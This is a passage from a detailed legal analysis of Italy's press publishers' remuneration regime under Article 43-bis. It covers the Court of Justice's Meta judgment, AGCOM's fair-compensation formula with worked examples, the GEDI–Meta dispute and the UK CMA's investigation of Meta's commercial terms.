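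The Court did not address this point, which Wolters Kluwer considers important, so it remains one Advocate General's view. It is also in tension with the Paris Court of Appeal's refusal to treat acceptance of X's terms as a licence from publishers.

Szpunar's view is persuasive for ordinary display, because a newspaper that posts an article on Facebook to reach readers has little reason to object when Facebook shows it to them. His view is less persuasive as a general account of consent, because a publisher that depends on Facebook for readers must accept terms it had no part in writing. Much depends on which uses those terms allow, and in autumn 2026 Meta was preparing to change them.

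### Meta's planned change of terms and the UK investigation

The change concerned Meta's commercial terms, which apply to businesses that use its platforms and services. In *CMA opens investigation into Meta's commercial terms*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) warned that the terms could let Meta collect content from the websites of these businesses, including publishers. Meta could then use the content to develop and provide its own products, such as AI features, without giving the businesses a choice about whether or how it did so.

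This would go well beyond the permission Szpunar discussed, which concerned articles that a publisher places on the social network. Terms of this kind could cover articles published only on the publisher's own website, so a newspaper might license its whole site for free merely by continuing to use Meta's services.

The conditions in the May judgment would not directly prevent this, because they limit national legislation, not private contracts. In the EU, a publisher could still argue that accepting such terms is not a genuine authorisation under Article 15. The judgment gives this argument some support, since the Court insisted on prior permission and a free decision by the publisher, but the Court has not ruled on consent given through standard terms.

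Meta planned to introduce the changes on 30 October 2026, then postponed them to 20 November after discussions with the CMA. On 28 October it paused them pending a consultation with industry groups. The CMA still opened its investigation two days later. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) notes that the case covers Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions, so the pause does not remove the reason for the investigation.

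The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web had raised concerns with the CMA. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* that publishers elsewhere in Europe had also asked EU and UK regulators to stop the new terms. Meta replied that there were "no grounds" for an investigation, as it had already promised not to change its terms without consulting publishers and others.

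British publishers cannot rely on Article 15, because the UK left the EU without adopting the directive. The CMA is applying competition law instead. It must show first that Meta is dominant in a UK market, and then that Meta's terms abuse that dominance by imposing unfair trading conditions on businesses that depend on it. Competition law deals more directly with the weakness of consent through standard terms, because the CMA considers whether the businesses had any realistic alternative to accepting them. But a competition case requires much more evidence than a copyright claim over a single article.

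The CMA can impose temporary measures during the investigation if it needs to prevent significant damage. Its powers over Meta under the UK's newer digital markets regime are limited because it has not designated the company as having "strategic market status", which would bring it under special rules. The CMA's board will consider the next proposals for designation in spring 2027.

The CMA's official case page, *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), lists the investigation as open. AiSeek's *CMA opens competition investigation into Meta’s business terms* (2026) reports that the CMA plans to gather initial information from Meta and others until January 2027, though that timetable may change. The CMA has not found that Meta broke the law.

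## Negotiating with the platform and getting its data

A newspaper that wants payment from Meta begins by asking it to negotiate. If Meta uses or intends to use the newspaper's articles, Article 43-bis then requires Meta to negotiate, supply the data needed to set a price, and keep the newspaper visible in search results during the talks. AGCOM can fine Meta only for failing to supply data.

| Duty | Begins with | Ends | AGCOM fine |
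|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | A request from either side | No fixed date | No |
| Supply data | A request from the publisher or AGCOM | On delivery, due within 30 days | Yes |
| Preserve visibility | The start of negotiations | With the negotiations | No |

### The request to negotiate

Article 43-bis does not expressly require platforms to negotiate. Its ninth paragraph assumes that negotiations take place and requires both sides to take AGCOM's criteria into account. Szpunar notes that Meta inferred a duty to open talks from this paragraph and the adjacent ones. The Lazio court worded its questions on the same basis. Meta had a reason to read the law strictly, since a strict law is easier to challenge, but the Court of Justice assumed that reading and still found the duty compatible with EU law.

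AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di individuazione dei criteri di riferimento* (2023) sets out the formalities. The request must be sent by certified email, which in Italy has the legal force of registered post, or by another method that proves receipt. The date matters because if the two sides have not agreed on an amount after thirty days, either can apply to AGCOM within the following sixty days. AGCOM will not admit a later application. The regulation neither provides for nor rules out a new request after a missed deadline.

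The parties can keep negotiating after the thirtieth day. In *Delibera n. 3/23/CONS* (2023), which adopted the regulation, AGCOM stressed that free negotiation in good faith comes first and that its own help is optional. The parties "may" also take AGCOM's criteria into account, but they can agree on a price by another method.

A platform would therefore find it hard to breach the duty to negotiate by bargaining badly, because attending, listening and rejecting the publisher's price counts as negotiating. A platform that never replies presumably does breach the duty, but AGCOM cannot fine it for that. The publisher's practical remedy is to take its own offer to AGCOM, which can decide even if the platform does not take part.

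Meta objected that even this much interferes with freedom of contract. The Lazio court had similar doubts and thought that only the will of the parties should govern licensing. Szpunar replied that the legislature may make negotiations fair once both sides have decided to negotiate. That does not fully answer the objection, because in Italy a publisher's request is enough to start negotiations. His better answer is that a platform needs permission to use protected articles anyway, so it must either discuss terms or do without the articles.

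### Closing the information gap

A newspaper can count the readers who reach its site from Facebook, but it cannot see how many people read a preview and scrolled on, or what Meta earned from the advertising around it. In its press release, the Court of Justice cites the revenue that a platform earns or expects from using the articles as an example of information only the platform has. Szpunar adds that supply and demand cannot correct the problem in this market because the largest platforms are near-monopolies and publishers depend on them. He considers disclosure indispensable to a fair negotiation.

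The twelfth paragraph of Article 43-bis requires platforms to provide "the data necessary" to determine fair compensation. AGCOM can request the data, as can a publisher, either directly or through a collective management organisation, which licenses rights for many holders at once. The regulation links the publisher's request to the criteria for calculating compensation, which include the platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's articles and the number of views and interactions. Any disclosure must comply with data protection law.

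AGCOM can demand more information than publishers can. At any time it can obtain whatever it needs to determine compensation, including the main parameters by which a service operates, and it can carry out inspections. For example, it could demand an explanation of how Facebook's recommendation system works if the calculation required one, which a publisher could not do.

Publishers also have an information advantage. The base amount excludes what they earn from readers the platform sends to their sites, and they know that figure better than Meta does. Yet only platforms must share data with the other side. During the first thirty days, Meta may have to respond to an offer containing a deduction it cannot check. Szpunar's statement that only platforms have the information needed to value the articles is therefore a little too strong.

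The deadlines can also leave publishers without data when they need it. Suppose the newspaper with the bridge story asks Meta on 1 March both to negotiate and to supply data. Meta can lawfully deliver the data on 31 March, the day the initial negotiating period ends. The newspaper then has until 30 May to apply to AGCOM, and its application must include a price. If Meta sends nothing, the newspaper must either name a price without the data or lose its chance to apply. A publisher should therefore ask for the data no later than it asks to negotiate.

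In practice, the process has been much slower. When AGCOM opened GEDI's case in September 2023, it invited Meta to make an itemised offer and send any relevant information, according to AGCOM's decision. It also suspended the deadlines until Meta had received the notice by international registered post. In October, Meta asked to see GEDI's application and its attachments. AGCOM did not decide on compensation until July 2025.

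### Keeping the data confidential

Publishers must keep confidential any commercial, industrial or financial information they learn in this way, and the AGCOM regulation adds that they must respect competition law. Both duties matter because publishers and platforms sell advertising to many of the same customers. Szpunar describes platforms as both suppliers to publishers and competitors with them. If a newspaper's advertising department learned how much Meta earned from advertising beside the paper's articles, it could use the figures to set its own prices.

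The Court relied on this confidentiality when it assessed whether the duty to provide data was proportionate. But the AGCOM regulation provides no fine for a publisher that misuses the information, so Meta would have to rely on general law. Publishers can reduce the risk by limiting access to the people handling the negotiation, or by having a collective management organisation receive the data for them.

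### One per cent of which turnover?

AGCOM can fine a platform that does not supply the data within thirty days of a request. The statute and the regulation set different ceilings:

- Article 43-bis, which Szpunar quotes, allows a fine of up to 1 per cent of turnover in the last financial year that closed before AGCOM notified the charge. It has no territorial limit.
- The AGCOM regulation uses the same percentage and the same year, but counts only turnover "on the national market".

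The difference is large for a multinational company. If a platform had a turnover of €20 billion, including €600 million from Italy, the ceiling would be €200 million under the statute but €6 million under the regulation.

The national limit looks deliberate, because the regulation's separate provision on media-monitoring and press-review companies repeats the statute's wording and does not mention the national market. Szpunar quotes the statute and summarises the regulation without commenting on the difference. Di Giorgi describes the ceiling as 1 per cent of the company's annual turnover, which fits the statute better than the rule that applies to Meta.

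The two texts are compatible because the statute sets a maximum and AGCOM has chosen a lower one. While the regulation stands, the Italian figure is what matters for Facebook. AGCOM has reserved the right to revise the regulation and could try to restore the statutory maximum.

The lower ceiling makes the fine easier to defend as proportionate but weakens it as a deterrent. Many publishers could use the same kind of data in their own claims, so a platform might prefer a modest fine to setting a precedent for disclosure. The regulation limits that option. AGCOM can still obtain the information through an inspection, and the platform cannot settle the fine early at a reduced rate, which Italian law allows for many other administrative penalties.

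### Visibility during the talks

The ninth paragraph of Article 43-bis also forbids platforms from limiting the visibility of publishers' content "in search results" during negotiations. According to the Court's press release, this prevents platforms from putting pressure on publishers or concealing what the articles are worth. For example, if a search engine pushed a newspaper's articles far down its results for a month, the newspaper would lose readers and might accept a lower price, and the search engine could cite the fall in views as evidence that the articles were worth little.

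The duty starts with the negotiations, which is one reason why Szpunar did not consider it a general obligation to carry news. It is less clear when the duty ends. The Lazio court described it in its questions as lasting until the negotiation is complete. The AGCOM regulation repeats the duty in its chapter on AGCOM's procedure, which suggests that it continues while AGCOM considers an application. But the duty still applies only "in the course of the negotiation", and a platform could argue that the negotiation ended when the two sides failed to agree. On that reading, a publisher that had just applied to AGCOM would lose its protection when the platform had most reason to retaliate.

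If a platform does reduce a publisher's visibility, the courts decide the consequences. An "unjustified" limitation can count as evidence that the platform breached Article 1337 of the Italian civil code, which requires good faith in contract negotiations. The platform can therefore defend itself by justifying the limitation. A search company might argue that it had changed its ranking for every site, and the publisher would have to show that its own fall was different, perhaps by comparing its traffic with that of similar newspapers.

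The visibility rule is also in tension with the exclusive right, because a platform needs permission to display protected content but must maintain the publisher's visibility during the talks, before it has that permission. The sensible reading is that a publisher that relies on the rule temporarily tolerates the existing display. The parties would have to settle in their contract whether the eventual price covers that period.

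### Does a Facebook feed count as search results?

Neither the AGCOM regulation nor the provisions of Article 43-bis that Szpunar quotes define "search results". The term clearly covers the links that a search engine returns for a query, and probably also the results of a search within Facebook. However, most people come across news on Facebook in their feed, which the platform fills without a query.

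The ordinary meaning of the words favours Meta. The preamble to AGCOM's decision also slightly favours Meta, because it cites the definition of an online search engine in a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that use online platforms. That definition concerns services that search websites in response to a user's query. The citation suggests that AGCOM had such search engines in mind, though it does not determine how a court should interpret Article 43-bis.

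Publishers can argue that the rule's purpose extends to Meta's feed, because Meta could put as much pressure on a newspaper by removing its articles from the feed as a search engine could by moving them down a page of results. But a court might hesitate to stretch the rule's wording that far, because the rule restricts a fundamental freedom and EU law requires such restrictions to have a basis in law.

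Szpunar's account of Facebook makes the problem worse for publishers. He argued that Meta itself uses articles when its algorithms recommend them to people who have not searched for them. That people have not searched helps show that Meta uses the articles, and so brings it within the Italian system, but it also makes it harder to call the feed a set of search results.

The Court of Justice repeated the Italian wording in its binding answer and left open whether the rule covers the feed. If it doesn't, a publisher could still argue that hiding its articles there was bad faith under Article 1337, but without the express support that Article 43-bis gives to publishers whose visibility in search results has fallen.

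### How the Court applied the Charter

Meta objected that all these duties infringed its freedom to conduct a business. According to the paragraphs of the judgment reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a measure limits that freedom if it has a sufficiently direct and significant effect on a business. The Court described an obligation to conclude a contract as a substantial limitation. Italian law requires platforms to negotiate but lets them leave without signing, so it does not impose that obligation.

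The press release lists the duty to negotiate among the restrictions on Meta's freedom, but the relevant paragraph of the judgment does not, and only the judgment is authoritative.

Meta also started from a fairly weak position. Unlike the Charter's other freedoms, the freedom to conduct a business is tied to what EU and national rules provide. The Court has long taken this wording to mean that public authorities may intervene broadly in business activity in the public interest. Szpunar went further, arguing that a restriction with a public-interest aim violates the freedom only in exceptional cases, when it is manifestly disproportionate or empties the freedom of its substance.

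The Court then applied the requirements of Article 52. Nobody disputed that the restrictions had a legal basis, since they are in Italy's copyright statute. The Court found that they left the essence of the freedom intact because, according to the CJEU's digest, they merely limit how far platforms can assert their interests in a contractual relationship. It also considered them suitable for serving the directive's aims.

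On necessity, the Court said only that no less restrictive measure was obviously as effective, which is a light test. Italy could, for example, have required platforms to send their figures only to the regulator, AGCOM, so that competitors would not see them. But publishers would then have had to make their offers without seeing the figures, and more disputes would have gone to AGCOM. The Italian rule interferes more with business secrets but gives the parties a better chance of agreeing on their own.

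Finally, the Court weighed the burden on platforms against the competing rights. Besides confidentiality, two features of the data duty counted in Italy's favour: the data appeared to be limited to what the calculation required, and the fine took account of the platform's means. The Court concluded that the duty seemed capable of striking a fair balance between the freedom to conduct a business, intellectual property and media pluralism.

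Throughout this analysis the Court relied on *Sky Österreich*, a 2013 judgment about broadcasters with exclusive rights to events such as football matches. EU law required them to let other channels show short news extracts for no more than the cost of providing access, and the Court upheld the rule. Media pluralism justified limiting what rightholders could charge in that case, but it supported the rightholders in Meta's case because the Court treated the survival of the press as a matter of pluralism.

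Meta had also invoked free competition, which is part of the same freedom. But Szpunar concluded that rules strengthening publishers' bargaining power promote competition. He saw a particular risk that platforms would abuse a dominant position, because they both supply publishers and compete with them.

The Lazio court dismissed Meta's action, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* reported on 9 October. The dismissal upholds the rules in general, but not every demand for data that AGCOM or a publisher may make under them. Each demand must still be limited to what is needed to determine compensation, and the same court has already annulled one in the GEDI case.

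### Different rules in different countries

Meta also argued that Italy had departed so far from the wording of Article 15, and from other countries' laws, that it was fragmenting the EU's internal market. A platform that operates across the EU could face a different negotiating procedure in each country, with its own deadlines and list of data to provide.

Szpunar accepted that there would be some fragmentation but considered it normal in copyright. Licences usually cover one country at a time, and rightholders organise collective management nationally. EU law mainly harmonises what the rights contain and lets each state decide much of how rightholders exploit them. He also named Belgium, France and Spain as other countries whose rules go beyond a bare exclusive right. In France, for example, AFP and the newspapers used the courts to obtain data from X.

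The Belgian law reached the Court of Justice through a separate challenge, Case C-663/24 (*Streamz*). The Meta judgment is relevant to that case but does not settle it, because the Court approved Italy's duties partly for their safeguards, which another country's law may lack. Under the Italian law, publishers must keep the data confidential, the fine varies with the platform's means, and either side can decline to sign an agreement.

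The freedom to decline a deal matters most for countries that want their regulator to impose a price. Szpunar had proposed that the Court approve national laws only if they did not restrict the parties' freedom of contract in a binding way. The Court left out that condition and instead required the obligations and penalties to be proportionate. A government defending a binding price could therefore argue that the Court had not ruled one out. Platforms would reply that the Court approved AGCOM's role on the understanding that nobody has to sign.

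## Calculating fair compensation

Once a publisher and a platform have each other's figures, Article 4 of the AGCOM regulation gives them a way to turn those figures into a price:

**Fair compensation = rate × (platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's content − publisher's revenue from traffic the platform sends)**

AGCOM applies the formula if a publisher and a platform cannot agree on a price. Each calculation covers one publisher and one platform. The rate can be up to 70 per cent, and it is applied to the base amount, shown in brackets.

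The ceiling of 70 per cent applies only to the base amount. The headline of FIRSTonline's *Agcom ok al regolamento sull'equo compenso per editori e giornalisti* misleadingly described it as a share of advertising revenue.

AGCOM makes this subtraction because it sees Article 15 as meant to close the "value gap", an unfair split of the money that articles generate online. An ordinary revenue-sharing contract would give the publisher a percentage of the platform's revenue without any deduction, while AGCOM's method also counts what the publisher gains.

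### The two figures in the base amount

The platform calculates the first figure. In July 2024, AGCOM's *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell'equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA* set out four steps for narrowing down its revenue:

1. Take the online advertising revenue in Italy from services that show news.
2. Keep the part that comes from eligible publishers, leaving out sites that are not registered news titles or do not address the Italian public.
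3. Keep the part that comes from protected content, leaving out bare links, very short extracts and articles whose protection has expired.
4. Keep the part that comes from the publisher making the claim.

The result is the platform's attributed revenue. A social network must also leave out what publishers upload to their own pages.

The publisher calculates the second figure, its referral revenue, by multiplying its website's advertising revenue by the share of visits that come from the platform. If the site earns €20 million from advertising and a fifth of its visits come from Facebook, its referral revenue is €4 million. The publisher then subtracts any commission it pays the same platform for selling the site's advertising space. It should also leave out visits that come from content the formula does not cover, so that both figures relate to the same articles.

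The calculation counts only advertising revenue, for both the platform and the publisher. If a reader arrives from Facebook and buys a subscription, the publisher does not have to deduct that money. AGCOM explains that such revenue is hard to trace to a particular platform and seems to be a smaller part of what publishers earn online. Leaving it out helps newspapers that rely mainly on subscriptions, because they can sell subscriptions to readers who come from Facebook without reducing their compensation.

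### The criteria that set the rate

Article 43-bis required AGCOM to consider factors including views, years in business and the number of journalists. AGCOM added compliance with codes of conduct and ranked seven criteria by importance. The 2024 note gives their weights, which the regulation omits. Each point in the table equals one percentage point of the rate.

| Criterion | What AGCOM measures | Points |
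|---|---|---|
| Views and interactions on the platform | The publisher's share of the total for all publishers there | 0 to 20 |
| Market relevance | Average monthly users of the publisher's online titles | 13 to 17 |
| Journalists | Average number working under national collective agreements | 10 to 14 |
| Publisher's investment | Growth in spending on technology and infrastructure over three years | 0 to 10 |
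| Platform's investment | Growth in the share of such spending that serves to show news in Italy | 0 to −7 |
| Codes of conduct | Whether each side follows recognised standards on journalism and fact-checking | Up to 6, less a discount if the platform complies |
| Years in business | Founding date of the publisher's oldest title | 1 to 3 |

A publisher can score at most 70 points, so its rate reaches the 70 per cent ceiling only if the platform earns no discount. A large publisher with an old title might score the full 54 points for views, audience, journalists and age, 5 for modest growth in investment and 3 for codes of conduct. Its rate would be 62 per cent, the same rate AGCOM gave GEDI in 2025.

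The investment criteria reward growth in spending instead of size, and they exclude staff and running costs. A small website that raises its yearly technology spending from €10,000 to €20,000 gets the full 10 points, while a newspaper group that spends €20 million every year gets none. This stops large groups from winning points merely by being large, but a publisher also scores badly after it has finished modernising.

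AGCOM based the 70 per cent ceiling on Italian and foreign agreements for news and comparable content, not on an economic calculation. It then adjusted for other interests, such as the parties' unequal bargaining power and the diversity of the press. It can change the ceiling as market practice develops. Meta brought a separate action against the note in November 2024. FIRSTonline reports that one AGCOM commissioner, Giomi, voted against the regulation.

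### A worked example

The figures below are invented. In each case the publisher earns €4 million from the readers that a platform sends it, and only the platform's attributed revenue changes.

| Attributed revenue | Referral revenue | Base amount | Payment at 62% | Payment at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10m | €4m | €6m | €3.72m | €4.2m |
| €5m | €4m | €1m | €0.62m | €0.7m |
| €3m | €4m | −€1m | None | None |

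Raising the rate from 62 per cent to the ceiling adds €480,000 to the payment in the first row. Halving the attributed revenue at the 62 per cent rate cuts the payment by €3.1 million, or five-sixths, because the deduction stays the same. A small change in either revenue figure has a larger proportional effect on the payment when the two figures are close.

In the last row, the publisher gains more from the platform than the platform gains from the publisher. Multiplying the base amount by 62 per cent gives minus €620,000, and the regulation has no rule for a negative result. Presumably the compensation is zero and the publisher owes the platform nothing, since Article 43-bis requires only platforms to pay.

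Even if the compensation is calculated as zero, the platform still needs the publisher's permission. The publisher can refuse, but it could then lose the €4 million it earns from the platform's readers.

At a rate of 62 per cent, each extra euro of referral revenue reduces the compensation the platform owes the publisher by 62 cents. The formula therefore partly protects publishers when a platform sends them fewer readers. Suppose that in the first row the platform shows the same articles but sends fewer people to the newspaper's site, and referral revenue falls by €3 million to €1 million. Compensation rises to €5.58 million, which makes up for €1.86 million of the loss.

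### Assigning advertising revenue to one publisher

No company's accounts show how much advertising revenue came from a particular newspaper's articles, so someone has to estimate it. The choice of method can affect the compensation more than all seven criteria combined.

Search engines sell advertising against the words people type, so they can more easily connect an advertisement to a page of results and the articles on it. Search companies told AGCOM that news brings in little money because few advertisers want to appear beside searches for it. However, an article can also appear in the results for a commercial word such as "cars".

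Social networks sell advertisers access to groups of people. An advertiser on Facebook can bid to reach women in Milan who like cycling, for example, but cannot choose to appear beside a particular article, so the advertisement below a news story may be unrelated to it. AGCOM therefore expects social networks to start with their total advertising revenue, estimate the part that comes from news, and divide that part among publishers.

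**Share of views.** The simplest method assumes that news earns a share of advertising revenue equal to its share of the items people see. This tends to favour the platform, because news is a small part of most feeds. A study that Meta commissioned from the consultancy NERA estimated that posts linking to news articles make up less than 3 per cent of what people see in their Facebook feeds worldwide. Meta objects when publishers use this method, saying that advertising revenue is not proportional to views.

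**Share of time.** A reader may spend much longer on a news post than on a friend's holiday photo, so this method tends to produce a higher figure. In its decision on GEDI, AGCOM called time the strongest of the available measures, since advertisers spend money where their customers spend time. It calculated the share of time on Facebook that goes to news as follows:

**News share = (proportion of online news users who get news on Facebook × average time spent on online news) ÷ average time spent on Facebook**

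Suppose that 30 per cent of online news users get news on Facebook, and that people spend an average of 20 minutes a day on online news and 40 minutes on Facebook. Thirty per cent of 20 minutes is 6 minutes, so the news share of time on Facebook is 6 divided by 40, or 15 per cent.

AGCOM's estimate may be less cautious than AGCOM claimed. AGCOM called it cautious because advertising revenue depends on more than time, but the calculation does not measure how long people read news on Facebook. Someone who glances at one headline there and then spends half an hour on a newspaper's site counts as much as someone who gets all their news from Facebook. The estimate is also too high if advertisers pay less to reach people while they are reading news.

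**Revenue lost without news.** A third method compares the platform's revenue with what it would earn if it carried no news, which an experiment could estimate by removing news from some users' feeds. This method favours the platform if people scroll to something else when there is no news. Social networks told AGCOM that other content can easily replace news, and the NERA study argued that news previews even reduce Facebook's advertising revenue by sending people to other websites. The method would favour publishers if people used Facebook less often without news, because the platform would then also lose revenue from the advertising around other content.

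This method has another problem when publishers claim one at a time. Suppose a platform would lose €40 million without any news, but only €1 million without one of ten similar newspapers, because readers would turn to the other nine. Separate claims would attribute €1 million in revenue to each newspaper, while dividing the whole loss equally would attribute €4 million to each. The regulation refers to revenue "deriving from" the use of a publisher's articles, which could describe either amount.

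The estimates AGCOM collected show how much results can differ between methods. The percentages in the next table come from studies of different countries and years, and AGCOM applied none of them to Italy. The euro amounts are hypothetical and assume that a platform earns €1 billion from advertising, one publisher accounts for a tenth of its eligible news, and that publisher's referral revenue is €4 million.

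| Measure of news on Facebook | News share | Attributed revenue | Payment at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items seen, worldwide (NERA for Meta) | Under 3% | Under €3m | None |
| Interactions, Canada | 5.3% | €5.3m | €0.81m |
| Posts, Canada | 8.9% | €8.9m | €3.04m |
| Time spent, United States | 13.2% | €13.2m | €5.70m |
| Time spent, United States, another estimate | 20% | €20m | €9.92m |

The two estimates of time spent differ a great deal, so to end the dispute the parties would have to agree on the data as well as the method.

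### Dividing the news revenue among publishers

The example assumed that the publisher accounted for a tenth of the news, but that share can also be disputed. GEDI based its claim on its share of page views across the whole Italian online news market, which it first put at 29 per cent. AGCOM objected that a publisher's position in that market may differ from its position on Facebook. GEDI's method would favour a newspaper with many loyal readers on its own site, even if Facebook users rarely saw its articles.

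Meta's method relied heavily on engagement, or how much people interact with a publisher's posts. AGCOM thought this rewarded only the best performers and neglected other aspects of journalism that count under the law. Because it lacked comparable figures from the two companies, AGCOM used GEDI's share of all Facebook posts by Italian publishers. That measure is easy to check, but it favours publishers that post often, whether or not anyone reads them.

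The largest adjustment may be for articles that publishers post themselves. According to Meta, links posted by publishers account for 90 per cent of views of news links on Facebook. AGCOM's note excludes content that publishers upload, but in the GEDI decision AGCOM included such content once Facebook's algorithms had shown it in other people's feeds. Szpunar takes the opposite view, that publishers have already accepted such uses.

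If his view prevails and only a tenth of the attributed revenue in the first worked example remains, that revenue falls from €10 million to €1 million. Most of the €4 million in referral revenue would also come from the publisher's own posts, and so be excluded under AGCOM's note. If referral revenue falls by the same proportion, to €400,000, the base amount is €600,000 and the payment at 62 per cent is €372,000. Subtracting the full €4 million instead would leave the publisher with no payment.

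AGCOM lets the parties choose the method, but they must explain it well enough for AGCOM to repeat and correct the calculation. If they don't provide usable data, AGCOM can make its own estimate from surveys, audience measurements and other outside sources.

### Does the formula favour large publishers?

Several of the criteria that set the rate give more points to publishers with bigger audiences and newsrooms. The base amount already grows with the popularity of a publisher's articles, so popular publishers benefit twice.

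AGCOM says it designed the bands to limit this effect. A publisher with fewer than five million monthly users still gets 13 of the 17 points for market relevance, and one with five journalists or fewer gets 10 of the 14 points for staff. For example, a hypothetical local news site might have been founded in 2015, employ four journalists and receive 0.3 per cent of all interactions with publishers' content on Facebook. If it had the same scores as the large publisher for investment and codes of conduct, its rate would be 48 per cent, compared with the large publisher's 62 per cent.

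Scores drop more sharply under the views criterion. A publisher with just over 0.1 per cent of the interactions gets 16 points, but one just below that threshold gets at most 10 and possibly none. The local site's rate could drop to 32 per cent if its share fell below that threshold.

For many small publishers, though, the base amount will matter more than the rate. If, as Szpunar says, they tend to gain readers from platforms, their referral revenue may exceed the platform's attributed revenue, and even a 70 per cent rate would then give them nothing. AGCOM's *Relazione di analisi di impatto della regolamentazione* (2023), its regulatory impact assessment, presents the deduction of referral revenue as a way to account for differences between publishers. It does account for them, but it reduces compensation most for the publishers that benefit most from platforms.

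AGCOM considered a different model, in which a platform would calculate one sum for all eligible publishers, to be divided among them according to the criteria. A small title might then have received something even if its own balance with the platform was negative. AGCOM preferred separate calculations for each publisher because they fit bilateral negotiations and still allowed publishers to make collective agreements.

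### Other objections

The formula leaves out what Meta gains from data about people who read news, which helps it target advertising. GEDI argued that the base amount should include these gains. AGCOM acknowledges in its note that a good part of what social networks gain from news comes from data and from network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. It excludes these benefits because it sees no reliable way to quantify them and believes that trying would cost both sides too much, including in litigation. As a result, the base amount probably understates what news is worth to a social network. The formula also leaves out publishers' indirect gains, such as greater visibility.

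Meta said that the rate for Facebook should be below 10 per cent. The first worked example gives some support to its objection that the rate is too high. The platform starts with €10 million and the publisher with €4 million. A rate of 50 per cent would close the gap, leaving each with €7 million. At 62 per cent, the publisher ends up with €7.72 million and the platform with €6.28 million, so the formula reverses the gap it is supposed to close. AGCOM can reply that publishers pay for the journalism, that the calculation omits the platform's indirect gains, and that the rate also serves the public interest in a diverse press. Those are reasons for a rate above 50 per cent, but they do not show why the limit should be 70 per cent instead of 60 or 80.

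**Some criteria have little to do with use.** A newspaper's age, for example, does not affect how much Facebook uses its articles. Yet the Court of Justice allowed only payments that relate to use, and AGCOM itself cites EU case law requiring the price of a licence to be reasonably related to the economic value of what the user receives. The formula largely meets this objection because the criteria only adjust a base amount that comes from use. If a platform does not use a publisher's articles, the attributed revenue is zero and the platform owes nothing. Age also accounts for at most 3 points. The number of journalists is harder to defend because it accounts for up to 14.

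The formula does not prevent disputes. AGCOM rejected the option of listing criteria without a base amount or a rate, partly because it expected clear and measurable elements to reduce litigation. But GEDI and Meta disagreed about most of the inputs in their case, and Meta went to court over AGCOM's requests for data. Still, with only a list of criteria, they would have been left to argue about the structure of the calculation as well.

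**Platforms without advertising would pay nothing.** A service that shows news articles but earns all its revenue from subscriptions has no advertising revenue to attribute, so its base amount is zero, even if news is the main reason people subscribe. The regulation requires the method for determining the base amount to take account of the platform's business model. That allows AGCOM to estimate advertising revenue in different ways, but does not clearly allow it to use subscription revenue instead.

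AGCOM wrote a separate rule for media-monitoring and press-review companies, whose customers pay them directly. The rule bases compensation on turnover, with no deduction for referral revenue. In its note, AGCOM treats 8 per cent of relevant turnover as the minimum, following an existing collective licensing scheme. A paid service that selects and supplies articles to its customers might fall under this rule. A subscription social network probably would not, so a publisher would have to negotiate a price with it on some other basis unless AGCOM revised the regulation.

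## Asking the regulator and the courts to settle the amount

If a publisher and a platform cannot agree on a price, either can ask AGCOM to name one. AGCOM named a price for GEDI and Meta on 10 July 2025, but Meta was free to reject it. The case took 22 months and covered one year of Facebook's use of GEDI's articles.

### The procedure

1. One side asks the other to negotiate. If they have not agreed on an amount after thirty days, either can apply to AGCOM within the next sixty.
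2. The applicant fills in AGCOM's online form and attaches the sum it proposes. Each application can name only one opponent.
3. The other side sends the data needed for the calculation and makes its own offer.
4. AGCOM calls both sides to a meeting, after which each has five days to add to its offer.
5. AGCOM decides which offer meets its criteria. If neither does, it sets the amount itself.
6. If the parties still do not sign a contract, either can go to the ordinary courts.

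The applicant can withdraw at any point, for example because the parties have reached a deal.

The statute gives AGCOM sixty days to decide, but AGCOM's regulation allows sixty working days, or about twelve weeks. A newspaper that applied on 30 May should have its answer by 29 July under the statute, but only in late August under the regulation. In the GEDI decision, AGCOM quotes both limits without explaining the difference. In practice, the difference matters less than AGCOM's habit of suspending the deadline while it waits for information, for a court ruling or for the parties to talk.

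The fifth step resembles final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses to settle players' salaries. In baseball, the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. But AGCOM can reject both offers, which gives the parties less reason to make moderate ones. The rules also do not specify what happens if both offers meet the criteria.

An offer can be based on purely commercial arguments when the case begins. But if the talks fail, AGCOM checks both offers against its criteria, so a publisher that wants AGCOM to choose its price should base that price on the formula from the start.

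### What a non-binding figure can achieve

AGCOM does not regard fair compensation as a regulated price. In the GEDI decision, it calls its figure a possible solution for two parties that cannot agree. It had gone further before the Council of State. According to that court's order (Consiglio di Stato, 2024), AGCOM argued that its figure binds neither the parties nor a judge, and that a publisher may go to court without applying to AGCOM first. It also said that its regulation does not oblige platforms to negotiate or to take part in the procedure.

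Describing the procedure as voluntary helped AGCOM defend the regulation, because a voluntary procedure can do a platform little harm. But that description is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's later assumption that Italian law requires platforms to negotiate.

Meta can therefore refuse to pay AGCOM's figure without breaking the procedure's rules, but it still needs the publisher's permission to keep using protected articles. A publisher in that position can sue in the ordinary courts' specialised business section and rely on a 1998 Italian law that forbids companies from abusing other businesses' economic dependence on them.

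The judge may set a different amount, but will have a reasoned calculation from a public authority that heard both sides. EU law also allows courts to base damages for infringement on what a licence would have cost, which AGCOM tries to estimate. Meta's best defence would probably be to deny that it used the articles at all, since AGCOM's view on that point does not bind the court either.

Damages may be the more natural claim for past use. *Gli Stati membri possono prevedere che gli editori di giornali abbiano diritto* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's Italian press release on the May judgment, describes payment that publishers receive when they authorise a platform to use their publications. GEDI's claim concerned articles from 2022, but GEDI did not ask Meta to negotiate until June 2023, so any contract would have had to license that use retroactively.

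GEDI's position also weakened over time. Its Article 15 right in articles from 2022 expired at the end of 2024, so by July 2025 it could no longer threaten to withdraw them, though it could still refuse permission for newer ones.

### GEDI's claim against Meta

GEDI opened the negotiation with a list of 48 websites. Meta doubted that all of them were news publications. In August 2023 GEDI cut the list to 25 and named a price for 2022, in a letter that reached Meta on 28 August. GEDI applied to AGCOM a week later, on 4 September, at the very end of the period allowed.

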